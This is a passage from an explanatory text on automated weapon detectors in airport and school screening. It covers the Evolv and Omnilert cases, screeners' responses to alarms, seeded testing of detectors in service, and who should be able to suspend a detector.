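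The calculation treats every search as equally burdensome, which is unlikely to be true. The existing tables may handle 600 searches a day, while 3,000 could create long queues and make people miss flights. Screeners who almost never find anything may also search less carefully. S therefore tends to rise as the threshold falls, which is another reason not to set the threshold very low.

### A school that raised the sensitivity

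In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, a maker of weapon scanners. The company's walk-through Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. More than 800 American schools had one. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and reduce false alarms.

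The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the previous rate. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the complaint's wider allegation that the scanner didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that the false-alarm rate climbed as high as 50% at settings that could detect them more reliably.

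If the scanner stopped half of all harmless pupils, its alarms meant little. Even with a detection rate of 100%, an alarm would only double the odds that a pupil had a weapon (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). In a school where one pupil in 1,000 carried a weapon, staff would stop about 500 pupils for each one they found with a weapon.

Evolv introduced another sensitive setting in 2023 to detect more knives. The company acknowledged that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to install conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. Keeping laptops out of the scanner can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. But the FTC pointed out in its complaint that diverting items also made the system more like a traditional metal detector, which costs less.

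The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as fully independent. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped the testers design the experiment and worked with them to remove negative information from the report. If a school put rates from such a test into Bayes' rule, the result could be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

The case was settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv agreed not to misrepresent its scanners' performance and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

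### Thirty days in the New York subway

New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans in 30 days, with 118 false alarms, 12 knives found and no guns. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024), the police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal blades or tools that passengers are allowed to carry.

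False alarms made up 4.3% of all scans, which is probably close to the false-alarm rate, since most passengers have no weapon. The share of alarms that were correct is harder to determine because it depends on what counts as a threat, which the police did not specify. If all 12 knives set off an alarm and all were illegal, 12 of the 130 alarms were correct, or about one in 11. If all 12 were permitted pocketknives, none of the alarms found a weapon.

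The figures can't show the detection rate, because nobody knows what the cleared passengers were carrying. Finding no guns in 2,749 scans isn't very informative either, because by the rule of three, that result is compatible with the scanners finding a gun on as many as one passenger in about 900. The police statement also didn't include the number of riders who refused a search, according to ABC News, and anyone carrying a gun had an obvious reason to refuse.

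### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside with friends after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which searches school camera images for guns, raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department officer had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

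Officers approached with guns drawn. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* says body-camera footage shows the officers handcuffing and searching the students. The officers found no gun.

Omnilert's staff reviewed the image before sending the alert to the school district. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The district's reviewers disagreed and canceled the alert. This should have lowered everyone's estimate of the danger, but the principal acted on the alarm without seeing the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, the state's inspector general for education reported that the principal had opened the alert on a phone, enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only later. The inspector general found that zooming in could cause someone to overlook the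 message.

False alarms were common there. The inspector general found that the software had produced thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required staff to notify the police. The students sued in November 2026, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that they count the rest, more than 99%, as false positives. The inspector general's figure doesn't fully support that claim, because a correct alert may not require police, for example if the camera has seen an officer's own pistol. Either way, an alert alone was poor evidence of a danger that called for armed officers.

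The software could have a very low false-alarm rate and still produce such numbers. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Nearly all alerts would still be false, because armed students are much rarer than false alarms.

The lawsuit also alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Whatever Omnilert's rating measures, a person could easily read it as a 90% chance of a gun. Suppose the rating is accurate for a set of images in which half show a gun. A rating of 90% then raises the odds of a gun from even to nine to one, multiplying them by nine. If only one in 10,000 of the images the software examines at a school shows a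 gun, the same rating means a chance of about one in 1,100. A baggage detector's score needs the same correction for rarity before a screener can read it as a chance.

An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the alarm on the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The officials who cancelled the alert didn't need to know which explanation was right, though settling the question might help the company improve its software.

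The district's superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check. After the students sued, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News in a statement that its system sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. By the cost rule, this is a good argument for a low threshold if a false alarm means that someone spends a minute looking at a picture. It is a much worse argument if a false alarm can bring armed police to a group of teenagers, because S then includes the risk that an officer shoots one of them. The district had chosen a threshold that suited review by trained staff but not the response that evening. An airport likewise has to choose its threshold and its response to an alarm together. If it later decides to call the police after every alarm instead of opening the bag, it has to apply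 the cost rule again before keeping the old threshold.

A lower threshold also can't prevent every miss. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and himself with a pistol while Omnilert's software was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software raised no alarm because the pistol wasn't visible to the cameras it was monitoring. The lack of an alarm was no evidence that the student was unarmed, since the software wouldn't have raised one either way. A baggage scan can fail similarly if a block in the bag is too dense for the X-rays to penetrate. If the detector would clear the bag with or without a pistol behind the block, a clear doesn't change the odds that one is there.

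## How human screeners use the detector

The threshold sets the detector's detection and false-alarm rates, but the number of weapons the checkpoint catches also depends on what screeners do after an alarm or a clear. According to a National Academies report on explosives detection, the detection and false-alarm rates of the person and machine together vary with how the equipment is used, including how fast bags go through it.

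A screener can lose the benefit of a good detector by ignoring a correct alarm. She can also trust a clear too much and miss a weapon she would have found without the detector. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measure how screeners respond to the detector as compliance, the share of alarms after which a screener reports a threat, and reliance, the share of clears after which she reports none. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false.

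### A detector that adds two firearms

In the earlier example of 100 bags with firearms, screeners alone found 85, the detector alarmed on 95, and screeners could find three of the five it missed. The example assumed that they accepted every correct alarm. Without that assumption, the checkpoint's detection rate is

checkpoint's detection rate = d × a + (1 − d) × r

where d is the detector's own rate, a is the share of its correct alarms that screeners accept, and r is the share of its misses that they find themselves.

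Suppose screeners dismiss 11 of the detector's 95 correct alarms. If they view every image and find three of the five firearms the detector missed, the checkpoint finds 87 firearms, only two more than without the detector. If they look less carefully at images the detector has cleared and find only one of the five, the total is 85, the same as without the detector. If they view only the images that set off an alarm, the total is 84, one fewer than without it. The detector's own detection rate is 95% in all three cases.

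### How often screeners ignore a correct alarm

Much of the evidence from professional screeners comes from a Swiss research group and the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, which also supplies training software for screeners. Their experiments mostly use simulated explosives detectors, which draw a red frame around suspicious material. These experiments are good evidence of how screeners respond to a detector's marks, but the numbers could differ for a detector of guns and knives.

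*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of using such a detector. In one, screeners judged each alarm on the screen. In the other, every bag with an alarm went straight to a search. Searching every bag with an alarm gave better detection than letting screeners judge the alarms or having no detector, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the detector.

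In 2020, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested whether screeners would ignore fewer alarms if more of them were correct. Huegli describes the experiment in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). Screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives (explosive material without a battery, detonator or wires) in images that showed each bag from two angles. They worked with one of three simulated detectors:

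| Simulated detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of equipment then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, and they accepted correct alarms more often than false ones. But with the first detector they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so the checkpoint did much worse on these than the detector would have alone. Screeners found complete bombs more easily, catching 79% to 88% of them even with a detector that caught only 21%.

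Using the detector at a real checkpoint is probably harder than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that simulated explosives appear in 1% to 2% of the images screeners see, and that almost all of these are inserted as tests. If 1.5% of images contained an explosive, only about 6% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment. Screeners might not accept as few as 6% of alarms, but they would have even more reason to expect each alarm to be false.

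In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues made the bombs harder to recognise by building them into laptops and other electrical devices. They analysed results from 98 screeners. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb, and had up to 15 seconds per image. The simulated detector had a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, and the screeners knew both figures.

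Screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms when the devices lay in separate trays, and 54% when they were inside bags. They accepted 13% of the false alarms for trays and 8% for bags. By the formula above, screeners and detector together found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. If staff had searched every bag with an alarm, they could have found 75%.

These rates also show that a dismissal was weak evidence against a bomb. For devices in trays, screeners dismissed 42% of correct alarms and 87% of false ones, so a dismissal multiplied the odds of a bomb by 0.42 ÷ 0.87, or about a half. The alarm had multiplied them by 0.75 ÷ 0.09, or about eight. A tray that a screener passed after an alarm was therefore about four times as likely as an average tray to contain a bomb. For devices in bags, it was about five times. If an airport considers an alarm a good reason to search,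 it should usually search even after a screener dismisses the alarm.

### Whether screeners trust a clear too much

Screeners in that experiment also missed 60% of the bombs that the detector failed to mark in trays, and 82% of those it failed to mark in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the detector. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from these percentages. A third group viewed the trays without a detector and found fewer bombs than the group that had one, so they must have missed about half of the bombs or more, even though no detector could mislead them. Nobody viewed the bags without a detector, so screeners might have missed many of the same bombs without one too.

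Screeners did much better when they could recognise the item. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), the detector also caught 75% of bombs, but these bombs weren't built into electronics. Screeners using it found at least 90% of them. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed.

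A screener who views an image for knives may also notice the wires of a bomb that the explosives detector missed. Alarm-only viewing would remove this protection, because nobody would see the wires if the explosives detector and the prohibited-item detector both cleared the bag. A better explosives detector would reduce the loss, but the airport should measure it before it stops viewing cleared images. A test with only guns and knives wouldn't reveal it.

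It is less clear whether screeners over-trust a detector for guns and knives. In June 2025, CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* announced an eye-tracking study of whether screeners concentrate less when they have such a detector and whether its misses harm their performance. CASRA had not yet analysed the data.

### A mark in the wrong place

A detector can also alarm on a bag that contains a threat but mark the wrong item, such as a hair dryer when there is a knife at the other end. Researchers call this a miscue. Marking the suspected item normally helps screeners. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) studied direct cues, which show where the suspected item is, as well as indirect cues and a system that users could adapt. Huegli and colleagues cite that work as evidence that direct cues can improve performance, but they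 suspected that a wrong mark would draw attention away from the rest of the image.

The study tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99, who each judged 534 images. Every screener had a detector with the same detection rate for bombs and the same number of false alarms. For one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on harmless objects in bags that also held a gun or knife. A third group had a mixture of the two.

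Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the detector produced miscues. The effect on guns was less clear, probably because guns are larger and vary less in shape. Screeners who saw a mixture of miscues and other false alarms did no better than those whose false alarms were all miscues. The second group may have learned that a wrong mark meant there was something else to find, which wouldn't be true at a checkpoint.

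In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students looking for knives in grey images missed most of them when there was a miscue. The effect was smaller in the Swiss experiment, but its participants were professionals viewing realistic coloured images. The effect might be worse when prohibited items are rarer than in the Swiss experiment, where 24% of the images held one.

A miscue can make a detector look better than it is. If a bag holds a knife and the detector marks a hair dryer instead, a laboratory that scores results by bag will still count a correct alarm. But the screener may look at the hair dryer and let the knife through. The airport should ask how often the detector marked the weapon itself.

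CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. It also recommends CT-based explosives detectors, because they produce fewer false alarms and therefore fewer chances for a miscue. None of the experiments on ignored alarms and miscues described here used 3-D CT images, so it remains uncertain how screeners treat marks on them. In *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) concluded that screeners used to flat images didn't need extensive training to do about as well with 3-D ones, and that a set procedure for resolving alarms could improve their detection further.

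### Missing what is rarely there

Screeners would miss some weapons even if they treated every alarm and clear sensibly, because people are worse at finding things that are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. Older research had already found that people overlook rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, while a baggage image stays on the screen until the screener moves on.

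When targets are rare, people report a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In effect, they raise their threshold for reporting a target. They also decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer of the objects in the image. Training doesn't remove this low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in TSA officers and radiologists.

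*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that improved detection was to insert short bursts with many targets and tell people whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

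Alarm-only viewing makes weapons less rare among the images screeners see. At the invented airport, one image in 100,000 shows a firearm if screeners view them all, compared with one in 3,160 if they view only those with alarms. That is about 32 times as many per image viewed, but still only 0.03%, far below the 1% at which Wolfe and colleagues found so many misses. So alarm-only viewing probably won't eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

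Airports already project stored images of weapons into the scans of real bags. Together with covert tests, these images raise prohibited items to about 2% to 4% of what screeners see. To reach 2%, the invented airport would need about 400 test images a day if screeners viewed every bag, but about 12 if they viewed only the bags that set off an alarm. The percentage would be easier to maintain with alarm-only viewing, but screeners would get much less practice.

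### Three ways of working compared

The table below applies the invented figures to the three ways of using the detector. The assumptions are that screeners accept 84 of the 95 correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, find three of the five firearms the detector misses, and send 2% of the harmless bags the detector clears to a search. Hand searches are also assumed to always find the firearm.

| | Firearms missed per 100 | Harmless bags stopped a day | Images viewed a day |
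|---|---|---|---|
| **Cue: screeners judge alarms** | 13 | 448 | 20,000 |
| **Cue: staff open every bag with an alarm** | 2 | 988 | 20,000 |
| **Alarm-only viewing: screeners judge alarms** | 16 | 60 | 600 |
| **Alarm-only viewing: staff open every bag with an alarm** | 5 | 600 | 600 |
| **No human views the image: the machine holds every bag with an alarm** | at least 5 | 600 | 0 |

In this example, opening every bag that triggers an alarm prevents 11 misses, while viewing the cleared images prevents only three. Viewing them would prevent more misses for items that screeners recognise well and the detector doesn't. The last row is marked "at least" because a passenger might move the firearm within the bag instead of taking it out, and the detector might then clear the bag. A passenger with a harmless bag has no prohibited item to remove, so somebody may have to release the bag anyway.

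Alarm-only viewing saves screeners a lot of time. At 15 seconds an image, viewing all 20,000 images takes about 83 hours, while viewing only the 600 with alarms takes two and a half. Opening all 600 bags would add 30 hours if each hand search takes three minutes, so the airport could open every one and still save time. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint with a false-alarm rate of about 5% could search every bag with an alarm without extra staff.

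Shorter sessions at the screen might also help. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 19* (2018) describes a study of working screeners. When workload was high, their detection of test images fell by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster. EU rules already require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing. But if the airport uses the time it saves to cut staff, the remaining screeners may be just as busy.

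### What a 15-second review can catch

A screener who gets only a mark and has 15 seconds can still be a good safeguard against items she recognises, such as a pistol or a bomb's wiring, because she doesn't need the detector's reasons to see them. When she can't tell what the marked object is, the experiments suggest that she dismisses many false alarms but also up to half of the correct ones.

Screeners may still do worse than the detector alone, even when it gives them more information. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students look for weapons in subway baggage with a simulated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One version showed only "Danger" or "Safe", and another also showed when the result was less certain. Zhou measured performance by d′, which is higher when someone detects more weapons for the same false-alarm rate. With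 the 90% detector and the extra information, the students' average d′ was 1.87, while the detector alone would have scored 2.56.

With the simpler messages, students did better than the detector alone at every level, but the gain shrank from about 70% with the worst detector to 11% with the best. Each group had only six students, none of them screeners, so the exact figures matter little. Still, the results suggest that an airport can't assume a person will improve on a good detector, even if the detector reports how certain it is.

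If fewer than half of the alarms are correct, CASRA advises airports to tell screeners to send every bag with an alarm to a search. Far fewer than half are correct at the invented airport, so this advice would apply there.

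## Checking the detector in service

In normal operation, staff discover the detector's false alarms but hardly any of its misses. At the hypothetical airport, about 600 false alarms reach the search tables every day. The detector also misses one firearm every 100 days, which passes through the checkpoint unnoticed.

Opening cleared bags at random wouldn't help much in checking the detector. If it catches 95% of firearms, only about one cleared bag in 1.9 million holds one, so staff who opened 100 cleared bags a day would find one about every 53 years on average. If the detection rate fell to 80%, they would still find one only about every 13 years. Even for an item 100 times as common, they would find a missed one only about twice a year at a 95% detection rate.

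An airport that wants to know how often its detector misses weapons has to put weapons into normal screening itself and count how many the detector catches. This is called a seeded test.

### What the alarm count shows

The daily alarm count is easy to collect, but it can only show that something has changed, not what. With an average of 600 alarms a day, chance alone would rarely take the count below 550 or above 650, so a jump to 900 that persists has some other cause. Somebody may have lowered the threshold, a scanner may have developed a fault, or passengers may have started carrying a new gadget that sets off the detector.

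A steady count is much weaker evidence that the detector is working properly. If the detection rate fell to 80%, the airport would get only one fewer alarm every 33 days, out of about 20,000 alarms in that time. The number of firearms that staff find would fall from about 69 a year to 58, but a yearly count of 69 could easily vary by 16 in either direction by chance. The number of firearms that passengers bring may also change, and the airport has no separate count of those.

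A fall in the alarm count can also be good or bad news. If a new version of the software halves the false alarms, it may have become better at recognising hair dryers, or it may give every bag a lower score, so that more weapons also fall below the threshold.

Comparing lanes is more useful. Suppose the airport has ten lanes, and each gets about 60 alarms from 2,000 bags a day. If one lane gets only 30 and the lanes serve similar passengers, a change in how people pack is unlikely to be the reason. The airport should test that lane's scanner and software settings first.

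### Projected images and real pistols

One kind of seeded test uses software to insert stored images of weapons into scans of real bags. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes TSA's use of these images to assess X-ray operators. They also test the detector, but only if the software adds them before the detector processes the scan. Even then, the test doesn't cover the scanner, which might have produced a poor image of a real weapon. An airport should ask its supplier when the software adds the images.

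Whether the software adds the test pistol before or after the detector runs matters more in alarm-only viewing, where the screener sees only the bags the detector has marked. If the software adds the pistol afterwards, she sees it only in bags already marked for something else, so the test measures whether she notices a pistol away from the mark.

The other kind uses real items. A tester packs a disabled pistol and sends the bag through like any other.

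| | Tests the scanner | Tests the detector | Tests the screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test object for image quality** | yes | no | no |
| **Weapon image added after the detector** | no | no | yes |
| **Weapon image added before the detector** | no | yes | if she views the image |
| **Real item in a bag** | yes | yes | if she views the image |

A test of a human screener works only if the screener doesn't know about it. Defense Daily reports on a 2009 inspector general's investigation into a TSA message that gave away descriptions of covert testers, including that they travelled as a couple. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised. Such a warning makes screeners look harder, whereas a fixed image classifier gives the same image the same score whether or not anyone expects a test. The airport can therefore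 test the detector openly, with a colleague waiting at the end of the belt to collect the test pistol.

When an airport covertly tests a whole checkpoint, it should save the detector's output for each bag, or it may blame the wrong part for a failure. Fortune (2015) describes a tester with a fake explosive taped to his back who set off a metal detector. Officers then patted him down and missed the explosive. Recording the result only as "not caught" would have hidden that the alarm had worked.

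### Twenty test bags a week

Suppose the airport sends 20 bags with disabled pistols through each week, varying the pistols and the packing, and investigates if the detector misses four or more. If the detector's miss rate is m, then

chance of exactly k misses = C(20, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k bags out of 20. With a detection rate of 95%, m is 0.05, and the chances of zero, one, two and three misses add up to 98.4%. The rule therefore triggers falsely in about 1.6% of weeks, or roughly once in 63 weeks. If the detection rate falls to 80%, the rule triggers in about 59% of weeks, so the airport finds out in less than two weeks on average. In that time the detector would miss about 0.4 more firearms than usual.

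A smaller fall is harder to notice. A detector that catches 90% of firearms misses twice as many as one that catches 95%, but the rule would trigger in only 13% of weeks. More test bags help, as long as the airport adjusts the number of misses it allows:

| Test bags a week | Investigate after | Triggers at 95% detection | Triggers at 90% | Triggers at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
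| 40 | 6 misses | 1.4% | 21% | 84% |
| 100 | 11 misses | 1.1% | 42% | 99% |

An airport that can run only 20 test bags a week can also add up the results from five weeks and apply the last row to the total. This is slower, but it catches some gradual declines that never produce four misses in one week.

A problem with one type of weapon may still not show up in the total. If the 20 bags contain ten types, with two bags of each, and the detector stops catching one type altogether, the four-miss rule would trigger in only about 23% of weeks. The airport could also investigate whenever the detector misses both bags of the same type. If the detector still catches 95% of every type, this will happen by chance in about 2.5% of weeks.

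When a rule triggers, the detector hasn't necessarily got worse. If its detection rate is 80% in one week out of 100 and 95% in the rest, then by Bayes' rule the rate will have fallen in only about 27% of the weeks with four or more misses. The airport should follow up with 100 more bags over the next day or two and use the 11-miss rule. The 59-bag test that a buyer might run before deployment would be unsuitable here, because a detector with a rate of exactly 95% fails it 95% of the time.

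A single miss is normal, since a detector that catches 95% of test bags misses one in 20 on average. But staff should scan the missed bag again a few times. If the detector misses the pistol every time, they have found a way of packing it that reliably avoids detection, and they should report this even if the weekly total looks fine.

### What covert tests have found

The best-known results are now more than a decade old. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95% of trials. *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (WTVR, 2015) gives the count as 67 failures in 70 tests. If the tests were independent, the exact confidence interval for the share of items caught is about 1% to 12%, so chance alone can't explain the low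 detection rate.

The audit behind the 95% figure examined body scanners, the software that marks suspicious spots on a generic outline of the body, and the screeners, according to its official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The summary doesn't mention X-ray images of bags, although people sometimes cite the figure as if it described baggage screening. It also withholds the number of tests and the results.

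John Roth, the inspector general at the time, told a Senate subcommittee that his auditors, who had no special training, had tested eight airports and found consistent results at all of them (Roth, 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). The technology, the procedures and the staff had all failed at times. He had designed the tests to examine the checkpoint as a whole, so they couldn't provide a detection rate for any one part. He also cited a 2014 audit of checked-baggage screening, which found that TSA had no process for identifying why equipment failed a test.

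Later audits found similar problems. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported vulnerabilities in screeners' performance and in equipment. International Airport Review repeated an unnamed source's claim that about 80% of those tests had failed. This figure isn't good evidence of improvement since 2015, because the testers may have used different items and hiding places. DHS OIG's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (June 2019) still described the problems found in covert tests as persistent and troubling. HSToday reports that covert tests of checked-baggage screening also found weaknesses in staff, procedures and equipment, and that TSA accepted all three resulting recommendations.

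TSA also runs its own covert tests. After a critical GAO review in April 2019, it concluded that neither its headquarters' tests nor its airports' tests were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it began Index Testing, a programme that uses specially trained teams, standard test items and a nationally representative sample of airports. The programme tracks detection rates for particular items over time, which an airport with a baggage detector also needs to do.

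### Equipment that gets worse

The scanner that supplies a trained network's images can wear out, even though the network's values don't. In December 2019, GAO reported that TSA had no process to ensure that equipment kept meeting its detection requirements after installation. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security had removed some explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and tested them in its laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements for detection rate, false-alarm rate, or both. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. Neither device uses a baggage X-ray, so the finding shows only that certified equipment can get worse without anyone noticing.

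The daily checks weren't designed to catch such a decline. To calibrate a CT scanner for checked baggage, an officer runs a kit of objects with different densities through it and sees whether they appear correctly on the screen. GAO pointed out that a machine could pass this check even after its ability to detect explosives had deteriorated.

TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each technology every two to three years. Because it can't use live explosives at airports, it measures how well components perform. According to GAO, TSA said in February 2026 that it had developed a test plan to measure how much the performance of installed CT systems has degraded. GAO had not yet assessed the results, and its recommendation remained open.

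A review every few years can reveal slow wear, but it can leave a sudden fault undetected for years. If the detection rate at the invented airport fell to 80% just after a review, the detector would miss between 22 and 33 extra firearms before the next review. Weekly tests with real pistols would probably reveal the fall within a month.

### When the old record stops applying

The airport trusts the detector because of its record under particular conditions. Some changes remove that reason for trust, even if every test so far has gone well.

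A software update is the clearest reason to recheck the detector, because a retrained network may miss weapons that the old one caught. The supplier should have to announce every update, including updates to the software that builds the scanner's image. The airport can save the scan of each seeded bag, which at 20 a week gives it 1,040 scans after a year, and then run both versions on the same scans. Even if each version misses 50 pistols, the new one may miss 30 that the old one caught. Somebody should look at what those 30 have in common before the airport installs the update. The comparison works only if the supplier hasn't trained on the saved scans. The airport should still send real seeded bags through the scanner after the update.

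A new scanner model also requires new tests, and so may a major repair.

When a new type of threat appears, the detector's test record still holds for ordinary pistols because the detector hasn't changed, but the record doesn't cover a weapon that wasn't in the tests. GAO gives an example from explosives detection. In March 2017, US intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist groups could hide explosives in laptops. Developing and testing new software for such a threat can take years, so the airport needs a temporary procedure, such as having screeners view every bag that could hide the new item.

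A change in procedure can have the same effect. On 8 July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Tammy Duckworth's office, cites press reports that covert tests had found some body scanners couldn't scan shoes, and that the inspector general thought the policy had created a new vulnerability. The scanners could have been working exactly as before. Similarly, if an airport tested a baggage detector on bags without laptops and then began letting passengers leave laptops inside, those tests might no longer justify relying on the detector.

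The airport should also stop relying on the old record if the follow-up to a seeded test confirms that detection has worsened, or if another airport with the same software reports a miss that staff can reproduce.

### Who can suspend it

Finding a problem does little good if nobody with the power to act hears about it. The inspector general sent the secretary of homeland security an urgent letter about the 2025 tests on 26 August. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported the following March that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. TSA had still not sent the required response to the audit, and the recommendations were unresolved. (According to Duckworth's office, TSA's acting head testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it.)

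Even without such restrictions, action can be slow. In 2015, TSA created a process for fixing vulnerabilities found in covert tests. By September 2018, officials had submitted nine vulnerabilities to it. GAO found that the process hadn't formally resolved any of them, and that deciding which office should start work sometimes took up to seven months. TSA later set a limit of 60 days for naming a responsible office and making a plan. Even 60 days would be far too long for a checkpoint to continue alarm-only viewing with a faulty detector.

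The supervisor on duty should therefore be able to end alarm-only viewing at once, without asking the supplier or a manager who has to keep the queues short. The airport should write down in advance which test results require this, so the supervisor doesn't have to defend the decision while passengers wait. The national authority needs the power to suspend a version of the software at every airport that uses it, because the same weakness may exist at all of them. The supplier should receive the evidence and look for the cause, but it shouldn't decide whether the detector stays in use.

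The usual replacement is for screeners to view every image, and they can leave the detector on while they do. Suppose its detection rate has fallen to 80%, and staff open every bag with an alarm. With alarm-only viewing, the checkpoint misses 20 firearms in 100. If screeners also view the cleared images and find three in five of those 20, the checkpoint misses eight. Screeners working without the detector would miss 15, as in the earlier example. Switching the detector off makes more sense if it has started alarming on a large share of harmless bags, or if someone may have tampered with the software.

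With the required breaks, this fallback takes about 125 staff hours a day to view all 20,000 images, compared with less than four for the 600 images in alarm-only viewing. An airport that has cut its staff to the level needed for alarm-only viewing can return to full viewing only by closing lanes or accepting long queues, and a supervisor who knows this will hesitate to suspend the detector. The airport should keep enough trained screeners available, by agreement with other employers if necessary, and keep them in practice by running some lanes with full viewing every week.

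A supervisor can suspend alarm-only viewing while staff run the 100 follow-up bags, then restore it within a day or two if the detector does well. If the tests confirm that its performance has fallen, the airport should not restore alarm-only viewing until someone has found the cause. If the supplier's remedy is a retrained network, someone should also test the new version first.
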